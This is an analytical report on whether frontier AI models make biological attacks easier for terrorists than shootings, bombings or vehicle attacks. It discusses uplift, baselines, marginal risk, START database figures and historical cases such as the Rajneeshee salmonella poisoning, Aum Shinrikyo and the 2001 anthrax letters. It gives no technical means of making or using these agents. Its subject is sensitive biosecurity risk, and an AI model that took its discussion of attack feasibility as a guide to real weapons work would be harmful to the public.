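# Does access to a frontier AI model make a biological attack easier for terrorists, compared with conventional attacks?

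## What does it mean for an AI model to lower the barrier to an attack?

Bioterrorism is the use of disease-causing organisms, or poisons made by living things, by people outside any government to kill, injure or frighten others. It has been rare, but since about 2023 researchers, AI companies and governments have studied whether general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could make it more common by giving attackers knowledge and guidance they would otherwise lack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence commissioned by governments, reports that several large developers released new models with extra protections in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a beginner develop a biological weapon. Skeptics reply that attacks with guns, bombs or vehicles need no laboratory, and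 that most of the information a chatbot can provide is already on the internet.

### Frontier models and biological weapons

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, but the term has no fixed technical meaning. Bengio and colleagues use it loosely for particularly capable general-purpose AI, while California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), a law on large AI developers, defines it as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company can check that number in advance, but it is only an indirect measure of the model's capability. The legislature expected the threshold to become outdated, and from 2027 a state department must advise every year on whether to change it.

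Many frontier models run on their developers' own computers, where the developers can add safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks). Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't then monitor how it is used or take it back. Specialized biological tools, which predict or design proteins and other molecules, are distinct from general-purpose models and usually require some expertise. That distinction is becoming less clear as general-purpose models learn to operate these tools for users.

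UNODA's *Biological weapons*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office, defines biological weapons as those that spread disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm people, animals or plants. Toxins are poisons from animals, plants or microorganisms, or synthetic copies of them. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans both kinds of weapon. A "biological attack" can therefore range from poisoning one person to starting an epidemic, and WHO's *Deliberate events* (2024) describes the same range.

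The two ends of that range differ mostly in contagion. A fact sheet for journalists by the National Academies (2004), the scientific advisory bodies of the United States, distinguishes contagious agents, which pass from person to person, such as smallpox, from agents that harm only the people directly exposed to them, such as anthrax and botulinum toxin. An agent is highly infectious if very few particles are enough to make someone ill, but some highly infectious agents are not contagious at all.

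Only a contagious agent can spread beyond the people first exposed. Suppose a release makes 100 people ill. If the agent is not contagious, the number stays at 100. If each patient infects half a person on average, new cases run 100, 50, 25 and so on, and the outbreak dies out at about 200 cases in total. If each patient infects two others, new cases run 100, 200, 400, 800, and keep growing until immunity, changed behavior or medical countermeasures slow the spread. With toxins and non-contagious agents, as with bombs, the number of people exposed limits the number of dead.

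### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

Uplift is how much an AI model improves what a person can do. The baseline is what people achieve with existing resources, usually the internet alone. Nobody can observe the same person's first attempt both with and without a model, so researchers compare groups of people, ideally assigned at random.

Uplift measures how much a model improves people's performance, so a model can answer every question correctly and still provide none. If 5 in 100 people complete a difficult task using only the internet, and 5 in 100 complete it when they also have a model, uplift is zero. The people who failed may have lacked equipment or practice, or they may have been able to find the same answers by searching.

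Testing whether a model lowers the barrier to an attack requires a comparison with what people can do without it. In an early exercise that Soice and colleagues ran in 2023, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, point out that no baseline group tried the same thing with a search engine. The exercise therefore could not show that the students needed a chatbot to get the alarming information they obtained.

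An AI model may provide uplift even where the facts are already public, because facts scattered over hundreds of technical papers are less accessible than an explanation fitted to one reader's question. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of the biosecurity organization SecureBio calls this a stark qualitative difference. Only a comparison with a baseline can show whether it changes what people manage to do.

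A ratio can mislead readers who don't know the starting figure. If a model raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, it is accurate to say that the chance has doubled, but 998 attempts in 1,000 still fail and the model made the difference in only one. A rise from 300 in 1,000 to 600 in 1,000 is also a doubling, but there the model made the difference in 300 attempts. Even the smaller increase matters a great deal if each success would kill very many people.

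A doubling of a very small chance of success is also hard to detect. For example, a trial might give the model to 75 of 150 people, raising their true chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. About four times in five, nobody in either group would succeed, and the trial would find no effect even though the model had doubled the odds. Partly for this reason, researchers measure easier steps at which more people succeed. Another reason is legal. Bengio and colleagues note that a study of real weapons work could breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so trials often use harmless tasks that require similar skills.

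Organizations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any gain in human performance as uplift, while Britain's AI Safety Institute ties the term to harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the gain of one model version over another, which involves no human users.

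Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what already exists without it. It depends on uplift, which is how much the model helps a person with a task, and also on how many people would misuse the model, what the safeguards stop and how much harm would follow. The baseline needs stating here too, because "without it" can mean without this model or without any AI. Suppose 2 in 100 people succeed at a task with the internet alone, 4 in 100 with an older open-weight model, and 5 in 100 with a new one. The new model adds one success per hundred people compared with the older model, and three compared with the internet alone.

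Both comparisons are in use. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk relative to existing models as well as other technologies, which gives a figure of one in this example. The California law does not count information toward "catastrophic risk" if the public can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Under this law, the availability of information from an older chatbot does not excuse a newer one, so the figure is nearer to three.

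### Easier, more likely, deadlier

People arguing about AI and bioterrorism often conflate three claims: that an attack becomes easier, that it becomes more likely, and that it would kill more people. To separate them, we can write the expected deaths over a period as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the deaths from each success.

Uplift most directly affects the chance of success, though sometimes it only reduces the effort required. A model might let someone finish in a week what used to take a month without changing the odds of finishing. The number of attempts depends on what people want. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, according to Transformer, yet biological attacks have stayed extremely rare, so ability alone does not produce attackers. An attack can become easier without becoming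 more likely if nobody capable of it wants to carry it out. Attempts could also increase without any gain in ability if a chatbot's fluent answers persuade people that they can do something they cannot.

Biological uplift can also differ in how many people would die. Help with a crude toxin and help with a contagious pathogen would both count as uplift, but their consequences differ by orders of magnitude. The California law sets its threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people in a single incident. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, tested only scenarios with at least 100 casualties. Both figures are minimums, and a large bomb could exceed either.

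Peppin and colleagues treat it as an open question whether making an attack easier also makes it more likely. They argue that even if models make information easier to get, getting it is only an early stage of an attack, and someone still has to make and release the agent. This is a sound reason not to read a test score as a probability of attack, but it does not show that the probability is unchanged.

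### Two comparisons with conventional weapons

A conventional attack is one with firearms, explosives, vehicles or blades. Asking whether AI makes a biological attack "easier, compared with conventional attacks" can mean asking which attack is easier for a person with a model to carry out, or how much the model adds to the expected harm from each kind of attack. These two questions have different answers under the invented figures below.

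| Invented case | Success without a model | Success with a model | Deaths if it succeeds | Deaths added per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack | 600 in 1,000 | 610 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Biological, not contagious | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Biological, contagious | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |

With the model's help, an attacker is still about 300 times as likely to succeed by conventional means. On these numbers, an attacker who gave up a gun for a non-contagious agent because a chatbot made it look feasible would kill an average of 0.02 people per attempt instead of 6.

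The model doubles the odds of success for the non-contagious attack and barely changes them for the conventional one, yet it adds ten times as many deaths through the conventional attack, because 10 extra successes in 1,000 attempts outweigh one. The contagious attack adds far more deaths than either, but that result depends entirely on the assumptions in the last row. If the chance of success with a contagious agent rose from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, the model would add 0.1 deaths per attempt, the same as in the conventional case. So a person can believe, without contradiction, that terrorists will go on preferring guns and that the main danger from AI is biological. The belief about danger depends on how probable and how deadly a successful contagious attack is, which is the hardest part to measure.

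### Who has the model, and which model

A novice is a person with little or no laboratory experience, but researchers define the group differently. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)*, a trial of computer-based tasks, counted people with little to no experience of complex biological experiments. For biology, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in a relevant life science, but excluded anyone with a degree in the field or equivalent experience. A result for one of these groups may not hold for the other, although both consist of "non-experts".

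Explanations of basic technique add little for a trained biologist, who might benefit more from quicker troubleshooting or help outside their specialty. An organized group has money and can divide the work, so its main obstacle may be something no individual tester faces, such as coordination or secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 50 specialists, similarly distinguishes general-purpose models, which may lower barriers for many users, from specialized tools, which may expand what sophisticated users can attempt.

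Experts disagree about which effect matters more. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. The argument for worrying about novices is that there may be many more of them. If a model gives each novice an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding and each trained biologist an extra 1 in 100, then 10,000 novices who try add as much danger as 100 biologists who try, though nobody knows how many people in either group would try.

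The answer also depends on when it was measured. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of model version, users, task and setting, not about AI in general. Policy has often lagged behind. A participant at the Federation of American Scientists' June 2025 meeting remarked that the research then shaping policy had appeared in 2024 and tested models from 2022. A finding of no uplift from that period is evidence only about those models. The baseline also changes, because ordinary search engines now display AI-written answers and a group restricted to "the internet" may be using AI without meaning to.

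Developers try to keep up by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will treat a model as more dangerous. In 2025 OpenAI applied its "High" category to GPT-5-Thinking, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level than any of its earlier models. According to Bengio and colleagues, both companies acted as a precaution, without definitive evidence that their models had reached the relevant thresholds. The fact that a model has triggered such protections is therefore not a measurement of uplift. Many thresholds are also defined in terms of increasing human abilities, without specifying whether the people in the baseline already use AI. A developer that compares each new model with people using the previous one could find a small increase every time, even as the total increase over what people can do without any AI keeps growing.

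## How have biological attacks compared with guns, bombs and vehicles?

Terrorists have killed very few people with biological weapons in recent decades, while attacks with guns, bombs and blades have killed thousands a year. The table lists some of the best-known cases, so it overrepresents attacks that killed many people or frightened a whole country.

| Attack | Weapon | Attackers | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
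| Restaurants in The Dalles, Oregon, 1984 | Biological, salmonella | Members of a religious commune | 0 |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Chemical, sarin | A wealthy cult that had recruited scientists | 13 |
| September 11, 2001 | Hijacked aircraft | 19 al-Qaeda hijackers | 2,977 |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Biological, not contagious | One government researcher, according to the FBI | 5 |
| Pulse nightclub, Orlando, 2016 | Semi-automatic firearms | One gunman | 49 |
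| New Orleans, 2025 | Truck | One driver | 14 |

### Biological attacks and failed plots

In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune in rural Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella. They hoped to keep enough voters at home to win a county election. The attack made 751 people ill, far more than are hurt in most shootings, but salmonella seldom kills and nobody died.

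Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that wanted to kill on a large scale, had a biological weapons program that failed despite the cult's resources. Aum had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, and it recruited some of Japan's most talented graduates, according to the terrorism researcher Peter Bergen in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US Military Academy. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organization GovAI, recounts several unsuccessful attempts to make agents such as anthrax, after which the cult gave up and made sarin, a nerve agent.

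The Tokyo subway attack of March 1995 often comes up in discussions of bioterrorism, but it used sarin, a chemical weapon. It killed 13 people by Bergen's count, in crowded, enclosed trains. Sarin does not spread from one victim to the next, so the attack doesn't show what a contagious agent would have done. The group responsible had scientists and a great deal of money, yet it failed with biological weapons and then killed fewer people with a chemical one than a single gunman later killed in Orlando.

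Anthrax letters sent to American journalists and members of Congress in the weeks after 9/11 killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US government and had access to highly secure laboratories, was solely responsible. Ivins died in 2008 without standing trial, and Righetti describes him only as a suspect. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the training and the laboratory that other would-be attackers lack.

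*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) summarizes databases kept by START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland. It finds that sophisticated biological efforts are extremely uncommon and limited to crimes involving insiders. Most people who pursue chemical or biological weapons have little relevant skill or experience.

Several terrorists have tried to make ricin, a toxin from castor beans. Bergen's examples are an al-Qaeda-linked militant in Britain in 2003, an Islamic State supporter in Cologne in 2018, and a doctor in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2025 who had links to the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan. None of them used a ricin weapon on anyone. The most famous ricin death, that of the Bulgarian defector Georgi Markov in London in 1978, was almost certainly a state assassination by the KGB or an allied intelligence service rather than terrorism by a private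 group.

### Shootings, vehicles and 9/11

Conventional attacks have killed more people with less preparation. Omar Mateen, an American inspired by the Islamic State, killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in 2016, in the deadliest terrorist attack in the United States since 9/11. Attackers using vehicles have needed even less equipment. Besides the 14 deaths in New Orleans, Bergen cites vehicle attacks in 2017 that killed eight people in Manhattan and one protester in Charlottesville.

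Organized groups have killed many more. Islamic State attackers killed 139 people at a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* compares that attack with the limited success of biological attempts. Hamas's attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, killed 1,150 people, according to the *Global Terrorism Index 2026*, an annual count by the Institute for Economics & Peace, an Australian research organization. The 9/11 attacks killed 2,977, not counting the hijackers.

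The difference in cost is just as large. Righetti cites estimates, adjusted for inflation, that al-Qaeda spent about $900,000 on the 9/11 plot and Aum about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. That is roughly $300 per death on 9/11 and about $4.6 million per death in Aum's Tokyo subway attack, or $2.9 million if we include the eight deaths from its earlier sarin attack in Matsumoto. These figures don't show a typical difference in cost, because Aum's money also paid for its failed biological work and 9/11 was exceptionally deadly. Still, a shooting or vehicle attack doesn't need even $900,000.

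Al-Qaeda in Iraq combined the two approaches in 2006 and 2007 by detonating a series of bombs containing chlorine. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers, told Bergen that the victims were dying from the blasts, not the chlorine. The group later became the Islamic State, which had some 30,000 fighters and at one point controlled more people than live in New York City. Even so, it produced mustard gas only at low concentrations. These were chemical programs, so they are only indirect evidence about biological weapons, but they suggest that money, recruits and territory are not enough to make an unconventional weapon deadly.

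### Omar Mateen and Bruce Ivins

Bergen compares Mateen with Ivins. Ivins was one of the leading biological weapons researchers in the United States, and Mateen had no training from any terrorist group, yet Mateen killed about ten times as many people. Technical skill therefore did not determine the number of deaths in these two attacks. Mateen used semi-automatic weapons, which are easy to get in the United States, in a crowded room.

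If an AI model taught a novice everything Ivins knew, and the novice then did what Ivins is supposed to have done, five people would die, about a third as many as in New Orleans. The novice would also need the materials and laboratory that Ivins had through his job. So for an agent that is not contagious, even a very large gain in knowledge might leave an attacker less dangerous than a person with a gun.

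However, the five deaths from the anthrax letters may be a poor measure of what an expert could do. Some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, which suggests the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible. Nobody knows how many people a researcher of Ivins's ability could have killed if he had tried to. Mateen was not a complete beginner either, since he had worked as an armed security guard. Bergen also chose the deadliest terrorist attack in the United States since 9/11 for his comparison, although most terrorist attacks kill few people or none.

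A bigger limitation is that anthrax is not contagious, so we can't learn anything about a pathogen that spreads by comparing the two men. Bergen describes decades of exaggerated fear about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, but argues that AI and synthetic biology could give future attackers abilities that earlier ones never had.

### How often have terrorists obtained these weapons?

Single cases can mislead, so researchers also count attempts. START's Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Database covers people outside governments who have pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons since 1990, mostly for ideological reasons. Righetti uses it to estimate how often terrorists who try to obtain such a weapon succeed.

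| Who was seeking what | Attempts | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, any of these weapons | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| Individuals, any of these weapons | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Anyone, biological agents | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Individuals, biological agents | 48 | 10 | 21% |

The rows overlap because the 130 include the 48 attempts by individuals to get biological agents. Individuals did about as well as everyone else at obtaining biological agents, but this estimate is rough because it is based on only ten successes. Righetti also cites an older study of the twentieth century, which found 14 cases of terrorists interested in biological weapons. The terrorists acquired them in eight of those cases, or 57 percent, but Righetti expects this figure to overstate the chance of success.

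A person who obtains a toxin may lose interest or be arrested before using it, and an attack that goes ahead may harm nobody. So "20 percent successful" does not mean that one biological plot in five killed someone. An edition of the database with data through 2020 attributed only 19 deaths to biological agents, across 123 events that included plots as well as attacks.

The successes in the table may not all be cases of obtaining a weapon. Binder uses "success" for the share of events that were attacks or attempted attacks. In Binder's more recent count, that share was 48 percent (284 of 593 events), close to Righetti's 45 percent. Some or all of the 263 successes may therefore be attacks and attempted attacks, in which case the share of plotters who obtained a weapon would be higher than the table suggests.

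Binder's figures also show that biological weapons have been much harder to use than chemical ones. Only 28 of the 284 attacks or attempts involved a biological agent. About a fifth of biological events got as far as an attempted attack, compared with about half of chemical events.

The biological category also includes very different weapons. About half of the biological events involved a toxin, and since 2011 every biological attack or attempt in the database has used one. Because the 20 percent success rate is based largely on toxins, it is not an estimate of anyone's chance of obtaining a contagious virus.

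Ideologically motivated events have become less common since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. Binder's team collected cases up to June 2024, about a year and a half after the release of ChatGPT, and recorded no new surge. This is weak evidence that early chatbots produced no wave of attempts, because reports of plots often appear long after the event and those chatbots were much less capable than today's frontier models.

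### How many people does terrorism kill each year?

The Institute for Economics & Peace counted 5,582 deaths from 2,944 terrorist attacks in 2025. That was 28 percent fewer deaths than in 2024 and the lowest total in its data, which begin in 2007. The worst year was 2015, with 10,882 deaths.

The institute's breakdown of how the largest groups operate is the best guide to the weapons involved. In 2025, armed attacks made up 78 percent of the Islamic State's attacks, and bombings nearly 16 percent. Armed attacks made up 76 percent of attacks by JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in West Africa, and 50 percent of those by the Pakistani Taliban. These are shares of each group's attacks, not of deaths worldwide, but the three groups were the deadliest of the year.

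"Armed" attacks can involve weapons other than guns. In three of the 20 deadliest attacks of 2025, all in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, attackers killed at least 158 people by beheading them or with machetes and other blades. That is eight times the number of deaths attributed to biological agents in START's database over three decades. None of the institute's descriptions of those 20 attacks mentions a chemical or biological weapon.

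Annual totals depend on which killings are counted as terrorism. GTTAC, which compiles data for the US State Department, counted 3,266 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2024 in its *2024 Annual Snapshot* (2025), about nine times the institute's figure of 365. Much of the violence there is part of a war, which makes terrorism hard to separate from other killing. The global total could be well above or below 5,582 without changing the comparison with biological attacks.

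The worldwide total is a misleading baseline for attacks in peaceful countries, because the institute found that only about 1 percent of terrorism deaths in 2025 occurred outside countries in conflict. Western countries had 57 deaths, including 28 in the United States and 15 in the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney. For a lone attack in the West, the relevant comparison is therefore dozens of deaths a year rather than thousands. The five anthrax deaths look more significant on that scale, although they occurred once in more than two decades.

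The gap between biological and conventional attacks is also smaller on average than the famous cases suggest. Righetti reports, from the Global Terrorism Database, that only about 25 percent of terrorist attacks in Europe and 11 percent in the United States killed anyone. Some of the attackers who killed no one probably wanted only to destroy property. START's *Terrorist attacks involving firearms more likely to be lethal than other types* makes this point about arson and explosives, and notes that attackers with guns more often intend to hurt someone.

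By comparison, 65 of the 284 attacks and attempts in Binder's count, or 23 percent, are known to have killed someone through the chemical, biological or radioactive material itself. The known deaths total 546 over 35 years, or 1.9 per attack, the same as the worldwide average for terrorist attacks in 2025. Most of these attacks were chemical, many took place during insurgencies, and for 28 of them the number of deaths is unknown. Unconventional weapons have therefore been about as deadly per attack as conventional ones, but terrorists have used them far less often, and biological agents have caused few of the deaths.

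### Missing plots and an epidemic that has not happened

All of these counts leave out plots that never became public. START relies entirely on open sources, so its database cannot include attempts that plotters abandoned without telling anyone or that police stopped and kept secret. General records of terrorism leave out even more plots. *Breaking taboos*, an article on why insurgents pursue these weapons, notes that the broader patterns in the Global Terrorism Database miss plots to use them.

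The missing cases make attempts look rarer than they are and probably make the success rate look higher, because successful attempts are easier to notice. If another 130 failed attempts to obtain biological agents went unrecorded, for example, the true success rate would be 10 percent rather than 20 percent. Binder suggests that failed and abandoned plots may reveal more about terrorists' abilities than successful attacks do, because they show where people got stuck.

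Conventional plots fail too. Security services in the West foiled 68 percent of plots by adults and 97 percent of those involving a minor between 2022 and 2025, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace. Comparing every known biological plot, including the hopeless ones, with only the shootings that took place would therefore be unfair.

Biological attacks can also go unrecognized. When people fell ill in The Dalles in 1984, health officials first suspected poor hygiene among restaurant workers. They did not learn that the outbreak was deliberate until a criminal investigation of the commune the next year. Unlike a shooting, a small deliberate outbreak can look natural, so some attacks may be missing from the record.

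The most important gap in the record is that no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, which Righetti defines as an outbreak of a contagious disease that causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years. Even the smallest such outbreak would kill more people than terrorism did in any year since 2007 except 2015. To illustrate with an invented figure, an outbreak that killed a million people would cause about six times the 158,987 deaths from terrorism between 2007 and 2025.

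We can't infer much about the likelihood of such an epidemic from 35 years without one. If the chance were 1 percent a year, there would be a 70 percent probability of seeing none in that time. Even at 8 percent a year, the probability would be about 1 in 20. The record therefore makes a high annual chance unlikely, but it is consistent with both 1 percent and one in a million. For the same death toll per epidemic, expected deaths would be 10,000 times higher at 1 percent.

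The same problem once applied to conventional terrorism. A list of attacks through September 10, 2001 would have contained nothing on the scale of the next day's attacks, and an average from that list would have been far too low. Almost all recorded attempts to use biological weapons also took place before capable AI models existed. If models make such attempts more likely to succeed, the past success rate will underestimate the future one, even if researchers have measured it accurately.

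## Why do most terrorists choose simple weapons, and could AI change that?

Terrorists mostly use guns and bombs because these weapons are easy to get and usually work. Some researchers conclude that AI help with biology would make little difference to what terrorists do. They argue that attackers want a reliable result, which guns, vehicles and bombs provide, while a biological project is slow and will probably fail. They therefore expect nearly everyone who wants to kill to choose a conventional weapon, even if a model makes the biological project somewhat easier. The argument fits most organized groups well, but it is weaker for the few people who want mass death for its own sake.

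### Weapons that already work

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes terrorist groups as conservative organizations, short of resources and under intense pressure. A failed operation can expose a group's network, deprive it of a safe haven or turn its supporters away. A new type of bomb that doesn't explode wastes time and embarrasses the group, and testing it beforehand gives intelligence services more chances to notice. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

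The Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 events from 1970 to 2019. *Going Viral* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek, 2022) reports that only 38 of them, or about one in 5,000, involved biological weapons.

Byman and Subrahmanian argue that terrorists adopt technology capably but seldom pioneer it. The 9/11 hijackers combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attack, and the Islamic State became powerful online using ordinary social media. Righetti notes that some in al-Qaeda were initially skeptical of even the 9/11 plan because of its scale and complexity.

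*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) discusses two attempts to list what makes a weapon or tool attractive to terrorists. Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman's 2007 list spells MURDEROUS: multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe. Audrey Kurth Cronin's list overlaps with it and adds qualities such as being cheap, mature and commercially available. A truck meets most of these conditions. A contagious pathogen could be far more destructive, but it is unreliable, complicated and unsafe.

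Glazzard and colleagues point out that nobody has tested either list against data. It is also unclear how attackers trade one quality against another. An attacker who cares most about destruction might accept a weapon that does badly on all the other qualities.

Groups under pressure also have reasons to innovate. Broekaert and Clarke describe a common pattern in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*: early experiments go badly, the group refines its methods, effective use rises sharply, and security forces then respond. The Islamic State built increasingly lethal vehicle bombs through this kind of trial and error. Their quality fell toward the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers had died. A hidden biological project offers fewer chances to learn from repeated use than a war does, so advice from a model might be more useful there.

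The substitution argument only requires conventional weapons to be more reliable than biological ones. Western police foil most plots, and many attacks kill nobody, but a biological project is even less likely to succeed. AI models could also help with conventional attacks. Byman and Subrahmanian expect low-level attackers to become modestly more competent, since they could use AI to research targets and plan. If both kinds of attack become easier, the gap in difficulty may not close.

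Terrorists have also passed over new methods that seemed within their reach. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might use computers as "a weapon of mass disruption." According to Glazzard and colleagues, nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organization. Terrorists turned to knives and vehicles instead. Since many criminals use hacking tools, this suggests that access to a new method is often not enough for terrorists to adopt it.

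### Why did al-Qaeda's biological program fail?

Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State both sought biological weapons but ended up relying on conventional ones. AI could remove some of the possible reasons for this but not others.

Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, thinks most terrorists choose simple weapons mainly because they have limited technical ability and difficulty getting materials. If that is right, a model that supplied some of the missing skill would remove part of what has held them back. Dass expects future chemical and biological attacks to be small and crude, and carried out by lone actors or independent cells.

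Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, argues that mainly counterterrorism has held back al-Qaeda's efforts to acquire weapons of mass destruction. Before 9/11, al-Qaeda recruited a Pakistani microbiologist and a US-trained Malaysian army captain, who set up a laboratory to work on anthrax. The American invasion of Afghanistan disrupted that work, and intelligence services later broke up other laboratories and plots. Harmouch argues that the danger is growing again because American forces have left Afghanistan and parts of Africa, and US agencies now see less of what al-Qaeda does there.

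Harmouch cites Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who credited the CIA and the National Security Agency above all for the absence of al-Qaeda attacks on the American homeland after 9/11. Morell was judging an agency he had led. The same agencies also pursued people who planned shootings and bombings, and many of those attacks went ahead in other countries. Counterterrorism probably stopped some work on biological weapons, but it doesn't explain why biological attacks were so much rarer than conventional ones.

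The groups may also have preferred the weapons they already had. RAND's *Implications of the Pandemic for Terrorist Interest in Biological Weapons* (2022) found that both had shown some interest in biological weapons but used conventional attacks instead. RAND considers either group unlikely to pursue biological weapons, given the difficulties and the easier alternatives. This is compatible with the other explanations, since a group that lacks skill and fears discovery has good reason to prefer simple weapons such as rifles.

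### How much easier would biology have to become?

Whether AI help with biology changes attackers' choice of weapon depends on how much it helps. In the invented figures used earlier, a conventional attack succeeds 600 times in 1,000 and a biological one succeeds once. An attacker who considered only those chances would choose biology if they valued a biological success more than 600 times as much as a conventional one. With a model, the figures become 610 and 2, and the threshold falls to 305 times. The model therefore changes the choice only for people who value a biological success between 305 and 600 times as much, and there may be very few of them. If a much better model raised biological success to 100 in 1,000, the threshold would fall to about six times, and many more people might switch.

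The time a weapon takes to build also matters. Righetti compares two people considering a biological weapon. One expects it to take a year, with a 1 percent chance of success, and the other expects three months and a 20 percent chance. The second person expects 80 times the chance of success per month of work, and seems much more likely to try. Righetti uses this example to explain why experts might attempt such attacks more often than beginners. The same reasoning applies to a beginner whom a model has made more capable, or merely more confident.

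That confidence could be mistaken. Glazzard and colleagues use the term "false affordance" for something a tool appears to make possible but does not. People misled might waste effort on a biological attack, and their conversations with the chatbot could give the police a warning or evidence.

The main gap in the substitution argument is that it leaves out the few people who have already chosen biological weapons. Even if AI changes almost nobody's choice of weapon, it could still matter a great deal by raising those people's chance of success.

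### Fear of infecting one's own side

Most groups would have a reason to avoid contagious weapons even if they became easy to make. COVID-19 spread to virtually every country and infected people regardless of religion or politics. Ackerman and colleagues argue that a group using a contagious agent would have to accept a significant risk of killing its own supporters. A government that gave such a weapon to a terrorist group would face a similar risk to its own population.

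Byman and Subrahmanian apply this reasoning even to the Islamic State, which has constituents despite its extreme violence. This is consistent with Righetti's account that both the Islamic State and al-Qaeda directed their scientists toward weapons that do not spread between people, such as chemical weapons and anthrax.

A group afraid of infecting its own supporters could still use a toxin or another non-contagious agent, but it would give up the main advantage of a biological weapon over a bomb, the ability to spread from person to person. This fear therefore mostly discourages contagious attacks, which could kill the most people.

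### Attackers with no side to protect

A few extremists have wanted to kill far more people than they could with rifles. In the 1970s, a Chicago group called RISE sought biological weapons to kill most of humanity so that enlightened environmentalists could repopulate the Earth. War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, lists a 1970s Chicago plot among several biological plots that killed nobody.

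Righetti says the ideologies of doomsday cults, eco-terrorists and anti-natalists (who believe that people should not have children) could motivate someone to cause an epidemic. Very few people who hold such beliefs are violent. The FBI has also begun to use the category "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who commit crimes mainly because they hate society and want to bring about its collapse. Byman and Subrahmanian consider nihilists and cults a bigger biological danger than terrorists with political aims. The reliability of guns matters less to people like this, because a successful shooting would not give them what they want.

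Lone attackers may also feel less restraint because they have fewer allies to protect, but they usually have less money and skill than an organization. Research cited by Righetti finds they tend to choose simpler plots. Ackerman and colleagues describe lone actors as particularly adept with biological agents, but only at the less sophisticated end. About 17 percent of recorded bioterrorism incidents involved idiosyncratic motives, such as a personal grudge or delusion, and people with these motives are most likely to attack individuals.

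The people with the least reason to hold back have mostly been the least able to build a dangerous weapon, while groups with money and scientists have usually had supporters they could lose. Aum Shinrikyo was an exception because it had both the resources and the desire to kill on a large scale, but its biological program still failed. If AI allowed one person to do work that used to need a skilled team, this pattern would weaken. That possibility is a stronger reason to doubt the substitution argument than any change in what large terrorist groups want.

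Righetti suggests that some attackers might also choose a biological weapon because it would be shocking and unprecedented, and that heavy news coverage of a dangerous new virus might prompt several attempts at once. The 2001 anthrax letters show how much fear a small biological attack can cause.

But an attacker who wants publicity doesn't need an epidemic, and a deliberate outbreak can be mistaken for a natural one, as happened at first in Oregon. Glazzard and colleagues find that terrorists have historically been quick to adopt new ways to communicate, from newspapers to social media, but have used whatever weapons were cheap and available.

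### Engineers among extremists

Terrorists are not usually elite scientists or engineers, according to Byman and Subrahmanian, but many have a technical education. For their book *Engineers of Jihad*, the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog examined the backgrounds of 335 jihadist, right-wing and left-wing extremists. Engineering was by far the most common subject among those who had attended university. Peter Bergen and Swati Pandey had earlier studied 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks, including 9/11 and the 2005 London bombings. More than half had attended university, and all the masterminds had degrees.

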